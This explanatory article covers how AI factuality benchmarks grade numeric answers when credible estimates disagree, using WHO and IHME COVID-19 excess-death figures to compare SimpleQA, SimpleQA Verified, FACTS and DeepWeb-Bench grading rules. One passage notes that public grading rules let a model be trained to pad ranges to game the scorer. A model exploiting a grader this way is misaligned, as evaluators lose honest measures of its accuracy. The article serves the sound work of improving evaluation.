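# Evaluating model accuracy when the ground truth is a range of credible estimates

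## Why some factual questions have a range for an answer

Researchers test an AI model's factual accuracy by asking it questions whose answers they already know. Most questions need only one reference answer. For example, a treaty has one year of signature, and a country usually has one capital. But some quantities have never been fully counted. Several competent organizations have estimated them, the estimates differ, and each has its own margin of uncertainty, so graders must first decide what to compare a model's answer against.

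The worldwide death toll of the COVID-19 pandemic is one such quantity. In May 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) report *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) estimated that the pandemic had led, directly or indirectly, to about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. A few weeks earlier, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington had published a higher estimate in the *Lancet*. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022) put the toll at 18.2 million for the same two years, with a range of 17.1 to 19.6 million.

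In its press release, WHO calls its estimate only a "range". *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), the paper that sets out the method, gives the range as a 95% Bayesian credible interval, which means that if the model and its assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true number lies inside it. IHME ran its model 100 times with varied inputs and used the spread of the results to get a 95% uncertainty interval. The top of WHO's interval is half a million deaths below the bottom of IHME's, so if both bodies were estimating the same thing, at least one interval misses the true number.

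### How the two estimates came about

Both bodies estimated excess deaths, the number of people who died of any cause minus the number who would have died without the pandemic. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) defines the excess for a country in a given month as δ = Y − E, where Y is deaths from all causes and E is the number expected in normal conditions. If 100 deaths were expected in a country and 140 occurred, the excess is 40. The excess includes people whom the virus killed and people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed, minus deaths that lockdowns prevented, such as road deaths. Its advantage over the official count of COVID-19 deaths, which stood at 5.42 million at the end of 2021, is that it does not depend on who got a test or what a doctor wrote on the death certificate.

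Nobody can observe E, because it describes a world without the pandemic. Y is a count, but only 100 countries had monthly national figures for it, including 51 of the 53 countries in WHO's European region and 6 of the 47 in its Africa region.

The WHO team estimated E by extending the trend and seasonal pattern of deaths from before the pandemic, using data from 2015 to 2019 for most countries. Where Y was missing, they used regression to measure how deaths in well-documented countries varied with the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that came back positive, lockdown measures, temperature, national income and the historic rates of diabetes and heart disease. They then applied the same relations to countries without counts. For India, they had data from 17 of 36 states and territories, which they scaled up by assuming that the states' shares of national deaths had not changed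 since before 2020. About two-thirds of the global total is based on observed deaths and a third on modelling.

IHME used a different method at almost every step. Wang and colleagues had weekly or monthly death counts for 74 countries and territories and 266 smaller regions. They computed E with six models, giving more weight to those that had best predicted deaths in the year before the pandemic. For places without counts, they used a regression on 15 variables to predict the logarithm of the excess death rate. Because only positive numbers have a logarithm, this step cannot produce a negative excess, and the WHO team suspects that it pushes some near-zero estimates upwards.

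Wang and colleagues also quote a third estimate, from *The Economist*, which used a machine-learning model to estimate the toll at 18.0 million up to 27 December 2021. The 95% interval, 12.9 to 21.0 million, contains both of the other estimates.

The gap between WHO and IHME is uneven from country to country:

| Excess deaths, 2020–21 | Msemburi and colleagues, for WHO | Wang and colleagues, for IHME |
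|---|---|---|
| World | 14.83 million (13.23–16.58) | 18.2 million (17.1–19.6) |
| India | 4.74 million (3.31–6.45) | 4.07 million (3.71–4.36) |
| United States | 932,000 (887,000–978,000) | 1.13 million (1.08–1.18) |
| Russia | 1.07 million (1.05–1.10) | 1.07 million (1.06–1.08) |
| Germany | 122,000 (101,000–143,000) | 203,000 (193,000–210,000) |

The WHO and IHME estimates agree for Russia. For India, WHO's estimate is higher, and its interval is wide enough to contain IHME's. For the United States, the intervals do not overlap even though WHO had death counts for the entire period, so missing data cannot be the main reason for the difference. The more likely reasons are the choice of E and IHME's decision to discard the latest weeks of data, for which registration was still incomplete.

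### Four reasons why published figures differ

Figures that seem to measure the same quantity can differ because the quantity is uncertain, because the sources define it differently or date from different times, or because a source is wrong. A range is the right answer to the question as asked only when the quantity is uncertain.

Uncertainty from measurement and modelling remains even when everyone agrees on the question and does the work competently. Some of it appears in the width of a single estimate's interval, and some appears only when teams with defensible methods get different results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) makes a related distinction between direct uncertainty, about the number itself, and indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the underlying evidence. A published interval mostly expresses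 direct uncertainty, but for excess deaths the indirect uncertainty is also large. *Impact of COVID-19 on mortality in coastal Kenya* reports that global estimates range from 14.8 to 19.8 million and attributes much of the spread to Africa, where South Africa was the only sub-Saharan country to contribute national mortality data.

The gap between the WHO and IHME intervals may also be partly due to intervals that are too narrow. *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* argues that IHME's are. IHME chose its variables in a preliminary step and then treated that choice as certain, so its final intervals leave out the uncertainty about which variables to use. The criticism comes from a rival team, but it concerns a documented step that any statistician can check. IHME did test its model by leaving out one location at a time and predicting it from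 the rest, and found a mean relative error of 0.85%. This is evidence of low bias, but it doesn't show whether the intervals are wide enough, because large errors in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero.

Figures that differ because they measure different quantities do not belong in the same range. If someone asks about the pandemic's toll and gets the answer "5.4 million", that is the number of deaths that governments reported as COVID-19, not a low estimate of excess deaths. A range from 5.4 to 18.2 million would therefore mix reported deaths with excess deaths. Estimates of excess deaths also differ slightly in what they count. IHME excluded the weeks of a heat wave in western Europe in the summer of 2020 to avoid attributing heat deaths to the virus, while WHO's 2022 estimates made no such correction. Evaluators can avoid these problems by defining the quantity more exactly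 in the question.

Revisions to estimates over time cause a similar problem. WHO first estimated about 3 million excess deaths for 2020, but by December 2022 its estimate for that year was 4.47 million, with an interval from 3.91 to 5.07 million. The later number replaces the earlier one, so a range that included both would treat an outdated figure as current. *The Economist* re-estimates its figures daily. WHO revised its global total from 14.9 to 14.83 million during 2022, and WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) mentions a further revision in May 2023. A question that specifies the date of the estimate, or asks for the latest one, avoids most of this problem.

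Estimates can also differ because of plain mistakes. WHO's first release put Germany's excess deaths at 195,000, with a 95% interval of 161,000 to 229,000. The team had scaled up the German death counts for 2016 to 2018 to correct for incomplete registration. This created an artificial dip in 2019, and the flexible curve fitted to the data followed it downwards, so the model's estimate of expected deaths in 2020 and 2021 was too low. The corrected estimate of excess deaths is 122,000, far below the entire original interval. Sweden's estimate was also corrected, from 11,300 to 13,400. An interval accounts only for the sources of error included in its model, and these do not include faulty input data.

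Whether a figure is a mistake or a defensible estimate can itself be in dispute. In *Conflicting COVID-19 excess mortality estimates*, Schöley, Karlinsky and colleagues (2023) accuse IHME of making mistakes. Their main case is Japan, where IHME estimated 111,000 excess deaths, *The Economist* 12,000, and the World Mortality Dataset, a collection of national death counts, −13,100. Japan recorded 2,836,833 deaths in the two years, so IHME must have expected 2,725,833, which is 0.9% fewer than in 2018 and 2019. That is hard to defend, because annual deaths in Japan had risen without a break for 20 years, and every two-year change from 2000 to 2019 was between +1.5% and +7.3%. Schöley and colleagues also call IHME's estimate for Germany implausible. That estimate, 203,000, is close to the one WHO withdrew, but two sources can agree because they share a fault.

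*Covid-19 related excess mortality*, a comparison of four models, finds that IHME's estimate is the highest in nine of ten countries and treats it as an outlier, though it also notes a reply to critics on IHME's behalf. IHME's global total is less clearly an outlier than its estimate for Japan. If *The Economist* is right about Japan and WHO is right about Germany, IHME overestimates excess deaths in the two countries by about 180,000 in total, which is about a twentieth of the gap between its global estimate and WHO's. Similar errors in many more countries could add up, but some of the gap may also reflect reasonable disagreement about regions with no data. Anyone writing a reference answer has to judge whether IHME's global estimate is credible, because that determines whether the upper limit of the acceptable range is near 16.6 million or 19.6 million.

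### How a benchmark grades an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with a question, a reference answer (what the benchmark stores as correct) and a grading rule for comparing replies with that answer. The reference answer may be a number, a range or a set of accounts. For quantities like excess deaths, it comes from one or more reference bodies, the agencies and institutes whose published estimates the benchmark accepts. Models reply in free text, and "nearly fifteen million" has to count as the same reply as "14.9m", so a second language model, the judge, often does the marking. It is given the question, the reference answer, the reply and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict. If the reference answer is "14.9 million" and the instructions don't mention other estimates, the judge may well mark 18.2 million as wrong, although it is the headline figure of a paper in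 the *Lancet*.

A *point answer* gives one number with no stated uncertainty. An *interval answer* gives a lower and an upper bound, sometimes with a confidence level such as 90%. *Accuracy* is closeness to the truth, measured in practice as closeness to the reference answer. The *credible range* is the span of values that the accepted reference bodies support for one quantity. It differs from a credible interval, which comes from a single statistical model.

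*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated source is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. *Coverage* measures this for intervals, as the share of questions on which the stated interval contains the value used as truth. The WHO team measured their own model's coverage by removing one country's data at a time, predicting them from the remaining countries, and checking how often the real counts fell inside the predicted intervals. The 50% intervals contained 59.3% of the counts, the 80% intervals 82.7% and the 95% intervals 91.6%, so the narrowest intervals were somewhat too wide and the widest slightly too narrow. This is a respectable result, but the test could use only countries that have data, and the team expects worse coverage in regions such as Africa. Similarly, a language model's coverage on questions with settled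 answers may not hold for contested ones.

*Overprecision* means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence, or one's own knowledge, supports, such as giving the world's excess deaths to the nearest thousand. *Honesty* means stating what one believes, with the confidence one has. Honesty differs from accuracy. A model exposed only to IHME's estimate could honestly report 18.2 million and be wrong by millions, and a model could also repeat WHO's interval correctly without believing it.

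### Tolerances and published intervals

Many numerical questions have a range of acceptable answers, which can come from a tolerance or an uncertainty interval. A tolerance is the margin of error that a benchmark's authors choose to allow, for example 5% either side of the reference answer, to account for rounding or small differences between editions of a source. An uncertainty interval is a range that a reference body publishes to show how precisely the evidence determines the quantity.

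A fixed percentage tolerance can be much narrower or much wider than the published interval. WHO's interval for the world reaches about 11% either side of its central estimate, so a 5% tolerance would reject values that WHO considers plausible. For India, the same tolerance would accept only 4.5 to 5.0 million excess deaths, while the published interval runs from 3.31 to 6.45 million. Peru has good death records, and *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* puts its yearly excess at 437 deaths per 100,000 people, with an interval of 431 to 442. A 5% tolerance would accept anything from 415 to 459. No single percentage suits both countries, because India's interval is more than twenty times as wide as Peru's relative to the central estimate.

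WHO, IHME and *The Economist* all label their intervals "95%" but build them in different ways, so a benchmark that adopts one of these intervals also adopts the assumptions behind it.

There are four main views on how to handle questions like these in a benchmark. The first is to accept any number close enough to the reference answer and leave out disputed quantities. The second is that when reference bodies disagree, a correct answer has to convey the disagreement. The third, drawn from forecasting research, is to ask the model for an interval and score it on both its width and any miss, using a single value as the truth. The fourth, from measurement science, is that the reference answer is itself an uncertain measurement, so a grader should judge the distance between answer and reference relative to the uncertainty of each.

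## First view: accept any number close enough, and drop disputed questions

Most factuality benchmarks accept any number close enough to the stored one and leave out disputed questions. In the version of this approach that Google researchers published in 2025, each stored number comes with an accepted range from L to U, and a point answer x is correct if L ≤ x ≤ U. This *containment rule* gives no partial credit.

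Accepting any close number is reasonable because someone who asks how many people visited a castle last year usually wants a number, and will use 2.11 million the same way as 2,111,578. Comparing one number with two bounds also leaves the judge model little to interpret, so different teams can grade the same replies and get the same scores. It also makes sense to drop disputed questions, since a model that repeats one of several conflicting reputable sources has made no clear mistake. Marking it wrong would penalize it for having learned from a different source than the one the question writer used.

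Benchmark authors prefer questions that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. But models also "fail" questions whose stored answer is mistaken or disputed, so selecting for difficulty also selects for bad questions. If 3% of the candidate questions are faulty, and models miss all of those and half of the sound ones, keeping only the missed questions raises the faulty share to about 6%. Authors who select questions this way therefore need some filter for disputed answers.

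### The original rule: correct to the last significant figure

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. Human annotators wrote each question to have "a single, indisputable answer". A second annotator then answered it without seeing the first one's answer, and the team dropped any question on which the two disagreed.

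For numbers, the judge's instructions required a reply to be correct to the last significant figure of the stored answer. For a paper with 120k citations, they listed "120k", "124k" and "115k" as correct, and "100k" and "113k" as incorrect. This rule accepts any number within an unstated range, here 115k to 125k, whose width depends on how the annotator wrote the stored answer. If the stored answer for global excess deaths were "15 million", anything from 14.5 to 15.5 million would pass. If it were "14.9 million", the range would shrink to 14.85 to 14.95 million, and WHO's revised total of 14.83 million would be marked wrong. The instructions were also inconsistent, since another example accepted 1.75 for a height stored as 1.73 metres.

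Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on two. This is good evidence that the judge is accurate on the benchmark as a whole, but weaker evidence that it applies the numeric rule accurately, because only 15.3% of SimpleQA's answers are numbers, and a typical sample of 300 replies would include fewer than 50 of them. They also had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, and the judge marked 56 of those answers wrong. Fifteen of the 56 were the judge's mistakes, 13 were the annotator's, and the other 28 came from faults in the data, so the team put SimpleQA's error rate at around 3%. One common fault was that reputable sources contradict each other, for example on when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Two annotators can agree on an answer because neither found the source that contradicts it.

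### How Google built SimpleQA Verified

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They first removed questions that shared a source page, near-duplicates (119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded) and questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their content. They then balanced the topics and answer types, which left 1,218 questions, and turned to conflicts between sources.

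They dropped non-numeric questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources gave more than one distinct answer, which cut the set from 1,218 to 1,117. For numeric questions, they had a language model with a code interpreter check whether all the sources were within 5% of SimpleQA's stored number. These sources were the original reference pages and the answers of models with web search. They removed the questions that failed, which left 1,073.

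The numeric step removed 44 questions, which is 3.9% of the set at that stage but a much larger share of the numeric questions. In the next step, Haas and colleagues sorted 201 numeric questions by kind of quantity. If those are the numeric questions that were left after the filter, it had removed 44 out of 245, or about 18%.

The team then rewrote the surviving numeric answers to include an accepted range, and deleted the instruction about the last significant figure. They set the range by kind of quantity:

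| Kind of quantity | Accepted range | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | Exact match | 89 (44%) |
| Quantities from about 51 to 10,000 | About 1% either side | 84 (42%) |
| Quantities above about 10,000 | About 5% either side | 12 (6%) |
| Codes, identifiers and data errors | None (not a meaningful quantity) | 16 (8%) |

Taken literally, these categories give some odd results. A count of 10,000 gets a margin of 100 either side, while 10,001 gets a margin of 500. For whole numbers below 100, a 1% margin is less than one unit, so the answer has to match exactly. The team applied the categories with some judgement, though. For the 1989 length of the Cape Town Cycle Tour, which was 105 km, it accepted answers from 103 to 107 km, a margin of nearly 2% either side.

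One of their examples asks for "the exact number of visitors" to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The stored answer is 2,111,578, so with a five per cent margin the accepted range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A model replied that the exact number, according to official figures, was 2,111,532. The new rule accepts this reply, which was incorrect under the old rule because its last two digits are wrong. That seems fair for an error of 46 visitors in two million. But the new rule would also accept 2,010,000, which is off by more than 100,000, even though the question asked for the exact number.

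### What the ranges did to the score

Haas and colleagues report the F1 score of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, after each stage of construction, so the effect of the new rule can be separated from the effect of removing questions. F1 here is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and the share it answered correctly out of those it attempted. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n questions not attempted, it works out as

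F1 = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

An incorrect answer therefore adds twice as much to the denominator as a question the model did not attempt. If the model attempts every question, n is zero and F1 is the percentage it answered correctly.

Removing the 44 numeric questions with conflicting sources raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.1 to 56.5. Rewriting the numeric answers with ranges, without removing any questions, raised it to 58.4. The model attempts nearly every question, so a gain of 1.9 points on 1,073 questions means that about 20 answers changed from wrong to right, or roughly a tenth of the numeric items. That is a large effect for a change in grading alone, given that 3.3 points separate the top two models on the finished benchmark. It also suggests that the old rule marked down many answers that most people would call right. The last stage kept only the 1,000 hardest questions, which lowered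 the score to 55.6.

### How the judge treats approximations and lists

To find where the old instructions failed, the team collected replies from several models, had the judge grade each reply ten times at a high randomness setting, and read the replies whose grades varied most. Recurring causes of disagreement included approximately correct numbers and replies that hedged or politely refused.

The new instructions reuse the citation example, with a stored answer of 120k and an accepted range of 118k to 122k. They count "119k" as correct and "100k" as incorrect. They count "around 100k" and "more than 50k" as not attempted, on the grounds that neither confirms nor contradicts the stored answer. This makes sense for "more than 50k", which is true but gives little information. It is harder to defend for "around 100k", because adding "around" turns a wrong answer into a non-answer and halves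 its penalty in the F1 formula. The instructions have no example of a close approximation, such as "around 120k". A judge would probably accept it, but could also mark it as not attempted based on the "around 100k" example.

A reply that lists several candidate answers also counts as not attempted, unless it eventually commits to one, which the judge then grades. In the original SimpleQA, a list that mixed right and wrong candidates was graded incorrect. Haas and colleagues explain that a model should gain nothing by listing several guesses in the hope that one is right.

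This is a sensible precaution when a question has one answer, but when there are several credible estimates, it also denies credit to an answer that reports them without choosing one. Suppose a benchmark stored 14.9 million as the number of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with the usual 5% range. "WHO estimates 14.9 million and IHME 18.2 million" would count as not attempted and get the same score as "I don't know". WHO's interval on its own, "between 13.3 and 16.6 million", would probably get the same grade, although the instructions don't cover intervals. "About 14.9 million, though some estimates are as high as 18 million" would probably be marked correct, because the judge ignores anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the stored one. So a model that commits to a number can also mention the disagreement without losing credit, but it gets no extra credit for mentioning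 it.

### Size is a poor guide to uncertainty

The accepted ranges depend on the size of the number, and only loosely on how well it is known. Haas and colleagues justify the 5% margin by saying that larger estimation margins are common for very large quantities. That is often true, but the Edinburgh Castle figure is large and is an unrounded published count. Sorting by size also doesn't solve the problem that no single percentage suits every country. Excess deaths in Russia and Germany would both get 5% either side, while WHO's intervals extend about 3% from the central estimate for Russia and 17% for Germany.

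A defender of the method can reply that disputed questions are filtered out before the ranges are applied. If every source is within 5% of the stored answer, a 5% range can hardly be unfair to anyone who has read one of them. The team also introduced the ranges to make grading more robust, without claiming that they describe the evidence, and allowed for exceptions. For example, the longitude of Lilongwe is stored as 33.7738, with an accepted range of 33.7586 to 33.8022. That range is lopsided and far narrower than 1%, so somebody must have chosen it specifically for that question.

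This defence works for quantities that several sources have measured independently. It fails when the sources all repeat one estimate, because their agreement doesn't show that the quantity was measured well. If only one organization has estimated a quantity, every web page will give the same figure and the question will pass the filter, even if the organization's own interval is wide.

### What the filter leaves out

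The 5% filter removes the questions on which estimates differ most. If a benchmark stored WHO's estimates of excess deaths and the only other source were IHME, the filter would drop the questions about the whole world (IHME's figure is 22% higher), the United States (21% higher), Germany (66% higher) and India (14% lower). Of the five totals compared earlier, only Russia's would remain, so a model's score would depend on the one case where the two bodies agree.

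The benchmark designers have good reasons for accepting this. Haas and colleagues wanted to measure how well models recall facts without tools, and argue that wrong or conflicting reference answers make it hard to tell real progress from noise. They report that models with tools such as web search get nearly everything right on the final benchmark, which suggests that few faulty answers remain. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they narrowed the scope to make factuality easier to measure, and that performance on short questions with one answer may not carry over to long replies full of facts.

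These reasons are convincing if the goal is to compare how much models remember, since a question whose right answer nobody knows adds noise. But people do ask about disputed figures such as the death toll of the pandemic, and a high score on settled questions is no evidence that a model handles disputed ones well. The model may have learned to give one confident number in every case, and a benchmark without disputed questions would not reveal this.

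Evaluators could keep many disputed questions by rewriting them. "How many excess deaths did WHO estimate in May 2022 for the previous two years?" has one undisputed answer, 14.9 million. The new question is fair and easy to grade, but it tests whether the model recalls WHO's figure, not what the model would tell someone who simply asked how many people died.

### How benchmarks grade numbers in 2026

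The research group Epoch AI still runs SimpleQA Verified. According to its page of the same name, it uses Google's grading instructions but reports the percentage correct instead of F1. Since August 2026 it has also told models that there is no penalty for being wrong and asked for their "single best guess". The models that Epoch re-tested declined an average of 15% of questions before the change and under 1% after it. The change makes it easier to compare what models remember, but it also discourages them from giving a range or two estimates.

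The older rule also remained in use after the original SimpleQA. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, that penalizes wrong answers and leaves abstentions neutral. The benchmark's judge requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, but it can also grade a reply as partially correct if it has too little or too much detail. If the stored answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partially correct. So is "28.1 million" when the stored answer is 28. Yet the same instructions count "100.2 million" as fully correct when the stored answer is "100 million", so the judge has conflicting guidance on extra digits. A partially correct answer neither gains nor loses points in the main score.

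Jackson and colleagues also require every question to have one correct answer, and they revise or delete ambiguous ones. For example, they deleted a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a given price. Artificial Analysis kept the four grades in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, and, according to its methodology page, updated more questions that were ambiguous or contained errors.

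Other evaluators set the tolerance by the type of answer instead of its size. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) requires exact matches for years and whole-number counts but allows a small tolerance for ratios, percentages and rounded decimals. This suits questions about a given document, where the right figure is stated in the text or can be calculated from it.

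Google's newer set of tests, the FACTS suite, combines both parts of the first view. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced four benchmarks and an overall score that averages a model's accuracy on them. In the benchmark that tests recall without tools, some numeric answers have accepted ranges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical reagent, which is stored as 206 °C with an accepted range of 203 to 206. A 1% margin would run from about 204 to 208, so this range must come from somewhere else, most likely from sources that report slightly different boiling points, in which case it is a small example of a range that reflects the evidence.

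Larger disagreements can get a question dropped. Three annotators checked each question and were told to mark the answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it or the topic was disputed. The team then dropped questions with inaccurate answers unless a simple correction could fix them. For the part of the suite that tests web search, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers all three raters considered correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. The pandemic's death toll would fail on uniqueness, and probably on stability too, because the estimates have changed so often. The recall benchmark also has a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the judge cannot tell whether the reply matches the stored answer. This grade does not cover doubt about whether the stored answer is correct.

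*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a judge that first records whether a reply commits to one answer, offers two or more candidates without choosing, or gives no substantive answer. A reply that names both WHO's estimate and IHME's would therefore no longer be grouped with "I don't know".

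## Second view: the answer must convey the disagreement

Under the second view, disputed questions stay in the evaluation, and the answer must make the uncertainty or disagreement clear by giving a range or reporting the competing estimates.

The main argument for this view is that a single number can mislead people even when it lies inside the credible range. Someone who asks how many people died because of the pandemic and is told "14.9 million" doesn't learn how wide WHO's range is, or that IHME's estimate is much higher. They may well assume that somebody counted the deaths. If they later read "18.2 million" in a newspaper, they will probably conclude that one of the sources made a mistake. If they need the figure to decide how much to spend on preparing for the next pandemic, the top of the range may matter more to them than the middle. A bare number also gives them no reason to ask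 a follow-up question.

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) make the related point in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that a model can answer correctly and still narrow its users' access to other valid answers. They define *epistemic coverage* as the share of all valid answers to a question that a system's answers include. When they repeatedly asked models to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they got only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200. The parallel with disputed estimates is imperfect, because two proofs can both be right, while the number of excess deaths cannot be both 14.9 and 18.2 million. But a second estimate is arguably more important than a second proof, since it helps the user judge how far to trust the first. Kirsten and colleagues also accept that a standard answer is often useful and don't want models to list every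 alternative every time.

### How DeepWeb-Bench grades a range

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Peking University released in May 2026, has a detailed grading rule of this kind. It tests AI agents that search the web and calculate answers from what they find. The benchmark has 100 tasks, each covering one industry. Each task is a grid of eight companies (or similar entities) by eight questions, which makes 6,400 cells across all tasks. Of the eight questions, one is about a figure that companies disclose, four require a calculation from several figures, two involve a projection or a hypothetical scenario, and one tests what the agent does when sources conflict or nobody has published the figure.

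Each cell's reference answer is a precise value, a range, or "not available". The prompt describes these three types and instructs the agents not to "fabricate precision". An agent that gives a single number therefore does so after being explicitly told it could give a range.

Domain experts wrote the reference answers and sorted the sources into four levels. Company filings and official rules are at the top, followed by research firms and statistical datasets with published methods, then reputable media and named analysts, and finally blogs and other informal sources. The top level accounts for 61% of the source records and the second for 24%. The levels are based on who published a figure and how, not on whether it is right, so WHO's withdrawn estimate for Germany would presumably have ranked near the top.

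DeepWeb-Bench's experts also labelled each cell "consistent" if independent sources agree, "divergent" if they conflict, and "single" if there is only one independent source. The "single" label addresses a weakness of Google's 5% filter, which cannot distinguish independent agreement from many pages repeating one estimate. For divergent cells, the reference answer is either a range or one value that the experts settled on themselves, with a note on how they reconciled the sources.

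The general rule for ranges is an *overlap rule*, which compares an interval answer with the reference range by how much they share. If R is the reference range and A is the agent's range, the share of the reference that the answer covers is

c = length of (A ∩ R) / length of R.

The answer gets full marks if c is at least 80% and the agent explains how it derived the range. It gets half marks if c is between 30% and 80%, or if the explanation is missing, and zero otherwise. A point answer counts as a range of width zero, so it covers none of the reference range and scores zero wherever it falls. Oddly, a bad miss on a precise cell can score more than a number in the exact middle of a credible range, because a number on a precise cell gets half marks for having the right sign and direction, even if it is far from the reference value.

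In cells that test conflicts between sources, the answer must also either fall inside the reference range or flag the disagreement and cite its cause. A point answer inside the range would meet this condition, but Xie and colleagues present the condition as a way to tighten the general rule, which suggests that a point answer still fails. On this reading, the condition also limits how wide an answer can be, because a range that extends beyond the reference range passes only if the answer explains the disagreement.

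### Three answers to the BYD tariff question

The question in one cell is how exposed the Chinese carmaker BYD is to the European Union's 2024 tariff on Chinese electric cars, as a share of the group's operating profit. The reference answer is 6% to 9%, with a central estimate of about 7%. The experts multiplied about 45,000 cars by an average price of 250,000 yuan to get revenue of 11.25 billion yuan. At BYD's tariff rate of 17%, the exposure is about 1.91 billion yuan, or roughly 7.3% of an operating profit of 26 billion yuan. The cell is labeled "consistent", so the range must come from imprecise inputs such as the average price, not from a disagreement between sources.

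An agent that finds the same inputs, repeats the calculation and answers "7.3%" gets zero under the general rule. An agent that answers "5% to 10%" gets full marks if it explains its method. So does one that answers "0% to 100%", although that range is almost useless to the user. The rule measures only how much of the reference range the answer covers, so it does not penalize excessive width.

A common alternative is to divide the length that the two ranges share by the length that they cover together:

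J = length of (A ∩ R) / length of (A ∪ R).

This ratio, the intersection divided by the union, is 1 only if the ranges are identical, and it falls when the answer is too wide or too narrow.

| Answer | Share of 6–9% covered | Mark under the general rule | Intersection divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 7% to 8% | 33% | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 6% to 9% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% to 10% | 100% | 1 | 0.60 |
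| 3% to 12% | 100% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0% to 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.03 |

The ratio solves the problem of excessive width but has other faults. It gives "7% to 8%" and "3% to 12%" the same score, although the first is too narrow and the second too wide. It still gives zero to a point answer, and also to any range that misses the reference, however narrowly. With WHO's interval as the reference, IHME's would score the same as "100 to 200 million".

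The BYD cell's version of the rule allows a tolerance of two percentage points on the central estimate and requires a mention of the tariff rate for full marks. It is unclear how the tolerance works with a range. If the grader applies it to the midpoint of the agent's range, "5% to 10%" passes and "0% to 100%" fails. If the tolerance also applies to point answers, "7.3%" passes. Either reading improves the result, but only for cells with such a tolerance.

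One can also defend the general rule for agents that answer in good faith, because they don't see the rule and would find it hard to derive "0% to 100%" by any sensible method. But the rules are public, so a developer could train a model to exploit them. Milder padding, such as "3% to 12%", is also easy to justify with cautious assumptions.

The 80% threshold can be too strict as well as too lenient. If the reference range for global excess deaths ran from WHO's lower bound to IHME's upper bound, 13.3 to 19.6 million, WHO's interval would cover 52% of it and IHME's 40%, so an agent reporting either would get half marks. An answer of "between 14.9 and 18.2 million", which conveys both headline estimates, would also get half marks. *The Economist*'s interval, 12.9 to 21.0 million, would get full marks because it is the widest.

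### Hallucinated precision and silent source choice

Xie and colleagues tested nine models. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 33.4% and the worst, Kimi K2.6, scored 16.8%. To find out why models lost marks, two annotators sorted 500 failed cells into five kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Top four models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated precision: an exact value where the reference is a range or "not available" | 22% | 38% |
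| Silent source choice: one of several conflicting figures, with no mention of the conflict | 18% | 14% |
| Incomplete derivation: the right inputs, wrongly combined | 31% | 24% |
| Scope drift | 15% | 12% |
| Retrieval gap: failure to find an available source | 14% | 12% |

The first two kinds are failures to convey what the evidence supports. Together they make up 40% of the stronger models' failures and 52% of the weaker models' failures. This is good evidence that models often give one number when they shouldn't, even when told not to. But the percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often each error occurs across all answers. Silent source choice may be a larger share for the stronger models because an agent has to find both sources before it can ignore one.

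The category of hallucinated precision also combines two errors of different seriousness. One question was about the profit margin on a Qualcomm chip line, for which no reliable figure exists. Qwen 3.6 Plus answered "52.3%" based on a blog post and scored zero. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range of 40% to 55% with a method and got half marks, and Claude Opus 4.7 got full marks for answering "not available". Presenting a blogger's number as fact is much worse than answering "7.3%" to the BYD question, but both would fall into the same category.

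The example of silent source choice concerns the change in the average price of cars made by XPeng, another Chinese carmaker. The reference range is a fall of 3% to 8%. MiniMax M2.7 found two authoritative sources with different figures but reported only the higher one, so it scored zero. It should have mentioned the conflict. The sources define the market segment differently, so giving both figures and explaining which definition each one uses would be better than giving a range.

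GPT-5.5 also graded the cells. Two people independently graded 200 of them, and their consensus agreed with the automatic grades at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) Kappa was above 0.90 on precise and "not available" cells. The disagreements were concentrated on range cells, where Xie and colleagues say the boundary of the tolerance is ambiguous. Some of this disagreement is avoidable. Agents return their lower and upper bounds in separate fields, so a program could calculate the overlap and leave only the explanation for GPT-5.5 to grade.

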